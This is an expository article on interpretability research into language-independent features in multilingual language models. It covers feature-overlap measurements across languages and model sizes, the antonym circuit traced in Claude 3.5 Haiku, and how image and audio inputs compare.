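# Language-independent features in language models, compared with features shared across text, images and sound

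## Features, layers and the three-stage account

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and many large ones do this in dozens of languages. Researchers have found parts inside these models that do the same job whatever the language, and they call these parts language-independent features. For example, one pattern of activity represents smallness and appears for "small", "petit" and "小". Many of these models now also accept images and sound, which raises the question of how far they process a picture or a recording like text in another language.

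Suppose someone asks a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then shows it a photograph of something very small and asks for the opposite of that size. Correct answers would reveal little about how the model produced them. It may use one part for smallness and another for oppositeness in all four cases, so that only the reading of the input and the choice of the output word differ. Or it may have separate machinery for each language and for pictures. For the three languages, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found largely shared parts, with a language-specific piece running alongside. The photograph is a harder case, and some terms are needed to pose the question precisely.

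### Tokens, layers and features

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. In *PatchLens*, an introduction to these methods for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines step by step. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so each position carries a running state, the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is selected using those scores.

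Here, sharing means that two inputs produce the same activity in the model's layers. Shared weights (the numbers fixed by training) are not enough, because the model applies the same layers and weights to every input, in any language.

What counts as "the same activity" depends on the unit being compared. Neurons, the individual computing units inside an MLP, are hard to use for this because a typical neuron becomes active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. From here on, "feature" means a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for one recognisable thing. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model can represent many concepts with only a little interference between them.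 In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's state x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

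where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature in a large learned dictionary, and each f, which is never negative, is the strength with which that feature is active. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the strengths, and the penalty pushes nearly all of them to zero. Templeton and colleagues built three such dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active. People, or other language models, then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

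The dictionaries capture only part of the model's activity. Those of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Dictionaries can also split a concept into pieces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve. They found none, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A concept that the model treats as one thing may therefore show up as several features, some of which could be tied to one language. The number of shared features found thus depends partly on the dictionary used.

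### Circuits, readings and interventions

A sparse autoencoder describes the state at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how the features there produce features in later layers, because the MLPs in between are not linear. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of test cases.

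An attribution graph, built from the replacement model, shows which features contributed to other features and to the output for a single prompt. The weight of a link is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the links into a feature add up to its input. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a particular task. Raw graphs can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as an uninterpretable "error node". The method also takes the model's attention as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended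 the graphs to explain part of this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each graph as a hypothesis about the real model.

The logit lens takes much less compute because it needs no extra training. It applies the unembedding step to the state at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and shows which word the state is closest to. If the state for a French prompt comes out as an English word at a middle layer, that is a clue about the format the model works in. However, the middle layers were not trained to be read this way, and early layers in particular often give nonsense. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which deals with how models choose between writing systems, restricts its readings to the last ten layers and treats them as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of cause.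 Readings for images can also mislead because some word always ranks first, even when the state corresponds to nothing that has a word.

The stronger evidence therefore comes from interventions, where researchers deliberately change a model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate one kind, activation patching, with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then copy the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the switch. Researchers can also set a single feature by hand. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they clamped it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

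Correlation can mislead without such checks, and *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) probably gives the clearest demonstration for images. Many studies find that the states for image and text grow more similar with depth, and conclude that the model is merging the two. Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens in 13 models with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, as expected, yet four standard similarity scores did not reliably distinguish the noise from the real image. This was mostly because the MLP weights push whatever passes through them towards the same few directions, regardless of content.

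A list of active features is also a poor substitute for a causal test, because it can miss a signal that affects the output or include one that has no effect where it is tested. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. About halfway through the layers, they found a signal that switches the output to English. It behaves like a single direction under patching, but no set of sparse features reproduced its effect. In later layers, the features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, but interventions at the prompt's last token did not change the output language. That signal might still act from another position.

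### How images and sound get in

Text arrives as entries from a fixed vocabulary. Images and audio don't, and designers have two main ways of bringing them in.

The more common design connects a separate network, an encoder, to the language model through a small adapter. The encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and the adapter converts these into vectors of the kind the language model expects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the encoder in Gemma 3 4B divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens, which join the text tokens in one sequence. Unlike text tokens, image tokens are not entries in a vocabulary. Models for sound often work the same way. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a common design that connects an encoder such as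 Whisper, which OpenAI built for speech recognition, to the language model through a light projection layer.

The alternative is to turn pictures and sound into discrete tokens from a finite codebook, so that the model can predict them as it predicts words. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model of this type that handles text, images and audio with a single training objective. Its audio tokenizer works at 12.5 steps per second of sound. At each step it finds the closest codebook entry, encodes what is left over with another entry, and so on. Forcing a continuous signal into a finite codebook loses some detail. The two designs can also be combined, as in the model described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), which receives both audio tokens and continuous audio vectors. Some recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, are trained on images from the start, whereas the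 older practice was to add vision to a finished language model.

These engineering choices affect the comparison with languages. French and English words enter the model in the same way, and the model learned both from text. In the encoder design, a photograph first passes through a separate network, often one trained to match pictures to captions. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) points out that such designs are built on the assumption that the encoder's output already carries fairly high-level meaning. So if an image token lines up with the word "small" in an early layer, the encoder may be responsible. Some of what would count as the early, image-specific stage also happens outside the language model. The discrete route doesn't fully avoid this problem, because LongCat-Next's tokenizers also contain pretrained encoders, with Whisper again used for audio.

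### The Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in a picture

The feature-level comparison between languages and images starts with the 2024 dictionary study by Templeton and colleagues. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on average in every example they showed.

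The bridge feature also fired on a photograph of the bridge, which was more surprising because the dictionary had been trained only on text. Other features linked text and images more loosely. One that fires on backdoors in code also fired on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery containing a USB drive.

This is suggestive but rather thin evidence for a shared middle. The examples are hand-picked, and the study looked at one layer, so it can't show where in the model the sharing begins or ends. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, disputes the bridge feature's name, objecting that most of the time when the feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues do report weak activity on other landmarks;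 only the strong activity is specific to the bridge. Their search for the photograph's features also needed a filter, because some features fired on many images regardless of content. The bridge feature ranked first only after they discarded the features that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift.

### Four claims

The best-known summary of later work on languages is the three-stage account. Early layers are specific to the input's language and convert the input into a common format, middle layers work in that format, and late layers turn the result into words of a particular language. Qian and Scherrer say recent research points to roughly this picture, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly identical internal representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers. The proposed extension, one version of which is called the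 semantic hub hypothesis, replaces "language" in this account with "modality" (a kind of input or output, such as text, images or audio).

Stated like that, the account bundles together four claims which can be true or false separately:

1. The same features fire. A concept activates the same directions in the middle layers whether it arrives in English, in Chinese or as a picture.
2. The same computation runs. The circuit that gets from "small" to "large" is one circuit, and it works on any of these inputs.
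3. The input and output stages are specific. Each language or modality has its own parts near the bottom of the stack and near the top.
4. Sharing grows with size. Larger models have proportionally more in common between languages, or between modalities, than smaller ones.

A smallness feature could fire on the photograph without affecting the answer, in which case the model would share the feature across text and images but not the computation. Conversely, a model may solve the same task for text and for images with two sets of parts that work alike but barely overlap. Only interventions can distinguish these cases, ideally ones that take a feature found in one language or modality and use it to change the result in another.

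When images enter a model through an encoder, an image-specific input stage is almost guaranteed, so finding one is weaker evidence for the three-stage account than finding a French-specific input stage would be. A model that answers questions about photographs in English has no image output stage to examine, so the parallel with languages is complete only in models that also produce images or speech.

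The evidence on how model size affects sharing is different for languages than for vision and language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) measures features inside individual models and reports more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. For vision and language, people usually cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) summarises as the claim that separately trained vision and language models come to resemble each other as they grow. Two separate models could do that even if a single model that handles both images and text kept them in separate parts.

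## How much is shared between languages, and whether it grows with model size

The claim that larger models share more between languages comes mainly from Lindsey and colleagues' measurements of Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model. They had traced a handful of prompts in detail and wanted to know whether the sharing they found was typical. If the same features activate on a text and its translation, but not on unrelated texts, the model must be representing the content in a format common to both languages.

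### Counting the features that fire in both languages

Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. For every paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they divided the number of features that fired in both versions by the number that fired in at least one. This fraction, the intersection over union, runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). As a baseline, they computed the same fraction for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

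Counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in a paragraph avoids having to match individual words between languages, which would be difficult because French and Chinese order their words differently and break into different numbers of tokens. But it also discards information, because a feature that fires weakly and only once counts as much as one that fires strongly throughout.

An example with invented numbers shows how the measure works. Suppose that at one layer an English paragraph activates 400 features and its French translation activates 380, with 260 in common. The union is 400 + 380 − 260 = 520 features, so the intersection over union is 260/520 = 0.50. Now take an unrelated French paragraph that also activates 380 features, 130 of them in common with the English one. The union is 650 and the result is 130/650 = 0.20. Those 130 features might respond to punctuation, to formal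 prose or to the position in the text, so they would turn up in almost any pair of paragraphs. To correct for this, divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375

A corrected value of 0 means translations share no more features than unrelated texts do, and a value of 1 means translations activate exactly the same features. Lindsey and colleagues plot the baseline next to the measurement and leave the comparison to the reader.

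The example also shows that "the proportion of features shared" can mean different things. Of the 400 English features, 65% also fire on the French translation, but the intersection over union is only 0.50. Intersection over union is also limited when the sets differ in size. If one version activated 400 features and the other 200, it couldn't exceed 0.50 even if all 200 were shared.

In both models, the overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as the three-stage account predicts. Haiku's overlap was higher than the smaller model's. The gap between the models was fairly small for English–French and larger for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. English and French spell many words the same or nearly the same way, so some of their overlap could come from the tokens themselves. Little of the overlap with Chinese could arise that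 way, so Haiku's advantage was greatest where a model would have to rely on meaning.

Even in the middle layers, though, most features that fire on at least one of two translations do not fire on both. The scale on Lindsey and colleagues' chart of this overlap is marked only up to 0.3. The overlap may be low partly because the dictionaries split single concepts into several features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they measure as a lower bound.

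Six months later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited these results in *Circuits Updates* and noticed that the overlap rises with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might accumulate more accidental activations and more features unrelated to meaning. Or the model might need some context before it can fully represent what the text is about, and that fuller representation might be more similar across languages.

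Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of their French translations, and the last sentences with the last. Sentences have about the same average length wherever they appear in a paragraph, so accidental activations should affect both comparisons equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results fit the explanation that the model has a fuller picture of the text by the end of a paragraph, which would make translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat this as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. If it holds up, no model has a single "percentage shared", because the number depends on the length of the text as well as on the layer and the pair of languages.

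### Two models, two dictionaries

The figure people usually quote, from Anthropic's summary for general readers, is that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The summary gives no layer or language pair for this figure and no indication of whether it was corrected for the baseline. That correction could change the ratio a lot. To continue with invented numbers, if Haiku scores 0.50 and the smaller model 0.24, both with a baseline of 0.20, the raw ratio is about 2.1, but the corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.05, a ratio of 7.5. If the smaller model's baseline were 0.05 instead, its corrected score would be 0.20 and the ratio about 1.9. "More than twice" is therefore best read as a rough sign that the gap is substantial.

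A bigger problem is that the comparison involves only two models, and Lindsey and colleagues disclose little about the smaller one. They list its depth as 18 layers in the chart's legend and call it "a smaller, less capable model" in the discussion. It is probably the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the circuit-tracing method, whereas Haiku was a commercial product. Besides size, the two probably differ in the amount of training data, the mix of languages in it and later training. In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues link the extra sharing to the model's capabilities, which is more careful than linking it to size, but elsewhere in the paper they describe sharing as increasing "with scale".

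Some of these other differences can change the overlap on their own. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained with different proportions of English. As English increased from 20% to 90% of the training data, the overlap between features tied to other languages and features tied to English rose from about 77% to 84%.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also affects how much is shared. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares a tokenizer that gives a second language a fair share of the vocabulary with one that gives it too few entries. With the fair tokenizer, the neurons that encode a given fact overlapped more between English and German, French or Arabic, while the overlap with Chinese changed much less. These comparisons exclude the overlap expected between neurons for different facts. The advantage generally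 remained among models with nearly equal factual accuracy, so differences in factual knowledge don't fully explain it.

Each model also needs its own dictionary. If Haiku's dictionary was finer than the other model's, feature splitting probably hid more of the sharing in Haiku, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one. But a dictionary can also represent one language worse than another, depending on the text used to train it. Even if both measurements are lower bounds, the difference between them could be too large or too small.

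### Measurements in other model families

Publicly available models allow comparisons between sizes within a family, where the training recipe varies less. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares features related to toxic language in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and looked for features that fire much more often on the toxic ones. They kept the ten most selective features per layer and computed the intersection over union of these lists for every pair of languages.

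The overlap was highest in the middle layers and among European languages, and much lower between more distant languages. In the larger model it was "somewhat stronger and more stable". The Qwen Team also used toxicity features found in English, without adjustment, to flag toxic texts in the other languages. This worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly for Amharic. The 8B model did better overall.

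This is weak evidence that sharing grows with model size. The study again compares only two models, with dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 features, and covers one narrow topic. The scores are also coarse because each list has only ten features. Two lists with five features in common score 5/15, or 0.33, and one more match raises the score to 6/14, or 0.43.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) covered more model sizes and did not use dictionaries. They studied how models choose a verb form that fits its subject, as in "I speak" but "he speaks". Using pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject, they copied the output of one attention head at a time (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) from one prompt's run into the other's. The size of the effect shows how much that head matters. Repeating this for every head gives a map of the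 important heads for each language, and the correlation between two languages' maps measures how similar their mechanisms are.

They ran this on five sizes of BLOOM, an open multilingual model family, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and on three sizes of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. Similarity between languages rose with size in some families and levelled off or barely changed in others. Higher accuracy on the task did not reliably go with greater similarity. The method covers only attention heads and one grammatical task, so it could miss growth in shared concepts, which Lindsey and colleagues measured. Still, the results count against any general rule that bigger models share more.

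The share of features common to two languages can differ much more between model families than between model sizes. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve the same school maths problems in six languages. They trained sparse autoencoders that allow exactly 128 features to be active at a time, and counted how many of these were active in both languages of a pair. The share was 87–96% in Gemma and 4–6% in Llama. The two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, had similar shares, which rose from 11–15% in the earliest layers examined to 50–62% in the deepest. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale.

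The data don't fully support that conclusion, because Gemma and Llama also differ in their training data and vocabulary. The percentages also include no correction for unrelated problems, so a feature that fires on any arithmetic counts as shared, which may explain some of Gemma's very high figure. Llama gave usable correct solutions in all six languages for only 60 of the 250 problems, compared with 202 for Qwen3-4B, so its dictionaries were trained on much less material.

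Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the shared features are interchangeable by swapping their values between languages and measuring how much the model's next-token prediction changed. They then trained a second set of dictionaries to make the features for different languages look more alike. The new dictionaries raised the similarity scores in nearly every layer of every model. They also made the features more interchangeable in all 25 Qwen layers tested, but in none of the 16 Gemma layers. Higher similarity scores therefore don't guarantee that features are more interchangeable between languages.

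Some evidence suggests instead that sharing decreases as models grow. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). They used the logit lens to check whether the states at intermediate layers were closer to the answers in the question's language or to their English equivalents. In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, the middle-layer states were closer to the English answers. In the larger models, the states moved towards the question's language, and in Gemma 27B they were closer to it than to English from layer 22 onwards. The paper concludes that larger models depart from the shared space and work more in the space of each individual language.

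The results from the models' answers are in line with this. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency across languages improved much less than their accuracy. In most of the models and tests, the models answered more accurately in languages whose internal states stayed closer to those for English, and those answers agreed more with their answers in other languages. Pushing the internal states towards English improved the smaller models' performance.

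This may not contradict the finding on Haiku, because the logit lens shows which words a state is closest to and doesn't count features. A larger model could use more shared concept features and also carry a stronger signal for the current language, which would pull the reading towards French or Chinese words. Treating closeness to English as the sign of a shared space also assumes that the space resembles English, and a language-neutral format needn't. But if sharing grew with size, we would expect larger models to give clearly more consistent answers across languages, and Lim and colleagues saw little such improvement.

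In these studies, larger models sometimes share more between languages than smaller ones, but not consistently. The clearest increases, for Haiku and for Qwen3's toxicity features, each come from comparing only two models.

### Sharing grows during training

What a model has learned may predict how much it shares between languages better than its size does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output for text in that language. Neurons related to all six languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German) counted as shared, and the other language-related neurons as exclusive. Both groups were tiny, at roughly 0.3% of all neurons.

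Among models of similar size, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with each generation, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. Within such groups, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual test scores. This is limited evidence of a link, because a group may contain only three models, each better than the last. Since the models in each group are about the same size, size can't explain the rise, and better or more extensive training data is a likelier cause.

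The most direct way to observe this is to follow one model through training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did this with BLOOM, whose developers released checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They mostly used the 560-million-parameter version and confirmed the main trends on the 7.1-billion-parameter one.

Researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the language of a text from the model's state at a single token. After the model's first 1,000 training steps, the classifier worked well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, it was much less accurate in some layers. Accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose up to layer 5, fell again until layer 14 and then recovered. The last layers need information about the language to choose the next word, but the middle layers had apparently come to rely on it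 less.

Next they looked for neurons that stand for particular concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they collected sentences with and without it and translated them into the other languages. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its activity separates the two groups, and kept the 500 best for each concept and language. By the end of training, any two languages shared about one sixth of their neurons for a concept. That is an intersection over union of only about 0.09 (83 shared neurons out of 917 different ones), but two random lists of 500 would share only a handful. A stricter baseline would be the overlap between lists for different concepts, because some neurons may respond to many concepts.

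The overlap between languages developed mainly between layers 10 and 17 of the model's 24, and it grew at later checkpoints. The early layers also contained many concept neurons, but few of them were shared across languages, which suggests that they respond to particular words. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the overlap of grammar features in BLOOM-1B also increases over training, and is higher among languages with a common script.

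An intervention supports the idea that these neurons come to represent the concept itself. Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 "earthquake" neurons found in Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept and had the model write from an empty prompt. The model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish at training step 10,000 and in English at step 400,000. Across all 200 concepts, activating neurons found in Spanish text mostly produced Spanish at the early checkpoint and English at the late one. By the end of training, the neurons still determined the topic but no longer the language, so the model probably defaulted to its most common one.

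### Does limited capacity force languages to share?

Riemenschneider and Frank explain their findings by compression. In their account, a model has a limited number of parameters, but early in training it has room for separate entries for "house", "casa" and "Haus". As it has to store more, it saves space by storing the idea of a dwelling once and adding the word for each language separately.

The growth of overlap during training fits this explanation, but overlap could also grow in a model with unlimited room. Learning that "house" and "casa" appear in similar contexts takes a lot of text, so the two representations might converge because the model gradually learns what the words mean. Separating these possibilities requires varying how scarce the space is.

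If scarcity drives sharing, a small model should share more than a large one trained on the same data. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests this prediction by measuring how well interventions transfer from one language to another on grammatical tasks. The prediction failed, as model size had no significant overall effect. Linguistic distance predicted transfer somewhat better in larger models, but this effect was weak. The Haiku result also counts against the simple version of the theory, because the larger model shared more.

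The results of Lim and colleagues are easier to reconcile with compression. In their account, larger models can encode and retrieve knowledge separately in different languages because they have many more parameters, as one would expect if smaller models used a common format for lack of space. Sharing could also depend on how much a model has to learn relative to its space, which needn't fall as models grow because developers usually train larger models on more data. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it means that comparing Haiku with the 18-layer model can't test it, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how their training data differ.

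In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), adding more translated text to the training data made no notable difference to how much models shared between languages. The models were trained on English and Finnish with varying amounts of translated text, and in all of them the proportion of strongly language-independent neurons peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15.

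Models trained separately, each on a single language, pose a more serious challenge to the compression explanation because they cannot save space by sharing features. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares such models using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two models place the same sentences close together and the same ones far apart. The similarity between models for different languages rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, but stayed near zero when the sentence pairs were shuffled. A more natural explanation than compression is that people write about much the same world in every language, so models that learn from the text end up with similar structures.

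This weakens compression as an explanation for why the structures are similar, but compression may still help explain why a single model uses the same parts for both languages. Two separate models can arrange their concepts similarly, but they can't share neurons. A multilingual model could in principle keep a separate but similar arrangement for each language, though limited space would favor using one for both.

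To settle the matter, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same multilingual data, and models of one size on different amounts of data. They would need to measure the overlap each time with comparable dictionaries and correct for chance. If the compression theory is right, overlap should fall as size increases on the same data, and rise as data increases at the same size. A rise with more data wouldn't be enough to confirm the theory, because the separate single-language models also became more alike with more data. If overlap stayed level or rose with size on the same data, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

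## One computation in three languages: the antonym circuit

The overlap counts show that translations activate many of the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't show what those features do. The model could represent smallness identically in French and Chinese and still find its opposite by a separate route in each language. To look for a shared route, Lindsey and colleagues followed one short task through Haiku, using three prompts that mean the same thing:

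- English: The opposite of "small" is "
- French: Le contraire de "petit" est "
- Chinese: "小"的反义词是"

Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. Haiku continues with "large", "grand" and "大". For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features across all layers. They then pruned the graphs and manually grouped features with related meanings.

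### From "petit" to "grand"

In the French prompt, the model receives the word "contraire" as two tokens, "contr" and "aire". Early features respond to the two tokens together as one French word meaning "opposite". They activate a group of antonym features, which also respond to requests for opposites in other languages. The antonym features are active in the middle layers at the quotation mark, the last token before the model produces an opposite.

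At "petit", features for smallness are active, and these too respond to words in many languages. The antonym features help the model get from small to large by changing which tokens its attention heads attend to. This activates a group of features at the last token that make words for "large" more likely in several languages, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say large".

A parallel pathway determines which of those words the model outputs. Some features respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text, others to the beginning of a French document. Together with the shared "say large" features, they activate features for saying "large" in French, which raise the score of "grand". Another shared group, for predicting some word for a size, has a weaker effect, and Lindsey and colleagues leave it out of their simplified diagrams.

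The English and Chinese graphs have much the same layout. The smallness, antonym and "say large" groups consist of largely the same features in all three languages, while the language track has different features in each language, which play corresponding roles. The track's effect is weaker and less direct in English, which seems to be the model's default output language.

The proposed computation can be written as

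answer = word(operation(operand), language)

where the operation is "antonym", the operand is "small" and the language is French. If the model really keeps these three parts separate, replacing one of them should change the answer in a predictable way and leave the other two intact.

### Replacing one part at a time

Lindsey and colleagues ran one intervention for each part. They replaced one group of features with another by setting the first to a negative multiple of its usual activity and activating the second, which they had found on a different prompt, at some multiple of its activity there. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

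| Part replaced | Where | Strength (old, new) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | −5×, +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | a word for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | Early features on the word for "small" | −0.5×, +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" (cold) | a word for "cold" |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | −5×, +6× | "大" (switched to Chinese) | "big" (switched to English) | "grand" (switched to French) |

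To change the operation, researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The synonym features are active at about the same depth in that prompt as the antonym features are in the original. After the swap, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, and the "say large" features fell to at most 20% of their normal activity.

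Synonym features are not antonym features with the sign reversed. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the model's state. The encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features all point in partly similar directions, and the most opposed pair of decoder vectors is only slightly opposed. This makes sense if both groups respond to a request for a related word but represent different relations.

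The strength of this intervention is a concern. Synonyms overtook antonyms when the features were set to about 4 times their normal activity, with a fairly similar threshold in all three languages, and the reported results use 6 times. The model would not reach such values by itself, so the intervention might work partly through connections that matter little in ordinary use. The hand-picked group may also contain only some of the features the model normally uses for this task, and so need a stronger intervention to make up for the missing ones.

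Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of scale. Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with features for other places. California features at twice their normal activity were enough to produce "Sacramento", but China features needed 8 times their normal activity to produce "Beijing". The researchers suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt set up. If so, synonym features at 6 times their normal activity fit the antonym prompt rather poorly, but about equally poorly in each language.

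The operand swap needed a much weaker intervention. At the word for "small", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the size features with heat features, which they had found by putting "hot" into the English prompt, and set the heat features to only 1.5 times their normal activity. The "say large" features dropped to 12% or less, while the antonym and language features stayed close to normal. Many other features simply respond to the words "hot" and "small", but Lindsey and colleagues picked the size and heat features because they had the most influence on the answer in the graphs.

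To change the output language, they replaced the features that detect the language of the text. The model still answered with a word for "large", but in the new language. When they switched French to English or Chinese to French, the shared features at the last token stayed at or slightly above their normal activity. When they switched English to Chinese, the antonym and shared "say large" features fell to between 65% and 76% of normal. At least in English, the language features also affect how strongly the content features are active. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* switches the language near the opposite end of the model, by changing a few features in the final layers.

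Some of the unchanged activity in these experiments isn't evidence of separation, because information in the model flows only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. A change at the last token can't affect the smallness features on an earlier word. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure also holds features below a chosen layer fixed, which makes some effects match the graph automatically, so they rely most on the model's actual output.

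### Why transplanted features are better evidence than overlap

A feature could be active in two languages but contribute to the computation in only one. For example, a heat feature might fire on the French word "chaud" because the word appears in similar contexts to "hot", while the model uses something else to find the opposite in French.

Adding the heat features found in English to a French prompt directly tests whether the two languages share them. The original French prompt is about size and doesn't suggest temperature, but when the features were added at "petit", the model answered "froid". If the French computation made no use of these features, the model should still have answered "grand" or produced nonsense. If they were tied to saying English words, it would probably have answered "cold". To produce "froid", the later parts of the French computation had to use the English-derived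 features as an operand, the antonym step had to work on them, and the language track had to keep the answer in French. The Chinese result is at least as informative, because shared spelling can't explain it.

This test shows that the three languages share an operand format, but not that the format is neutral. A model that turned French and Chinese into an English-like internal format, and translated the result back at the end, could also pass. In addition, all the replacement features for operations and operands came from English prompts. Swapping heat features found in Chinese into an English prompt would show whether the transfer works equally well in the other direction.

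### The missing attention step

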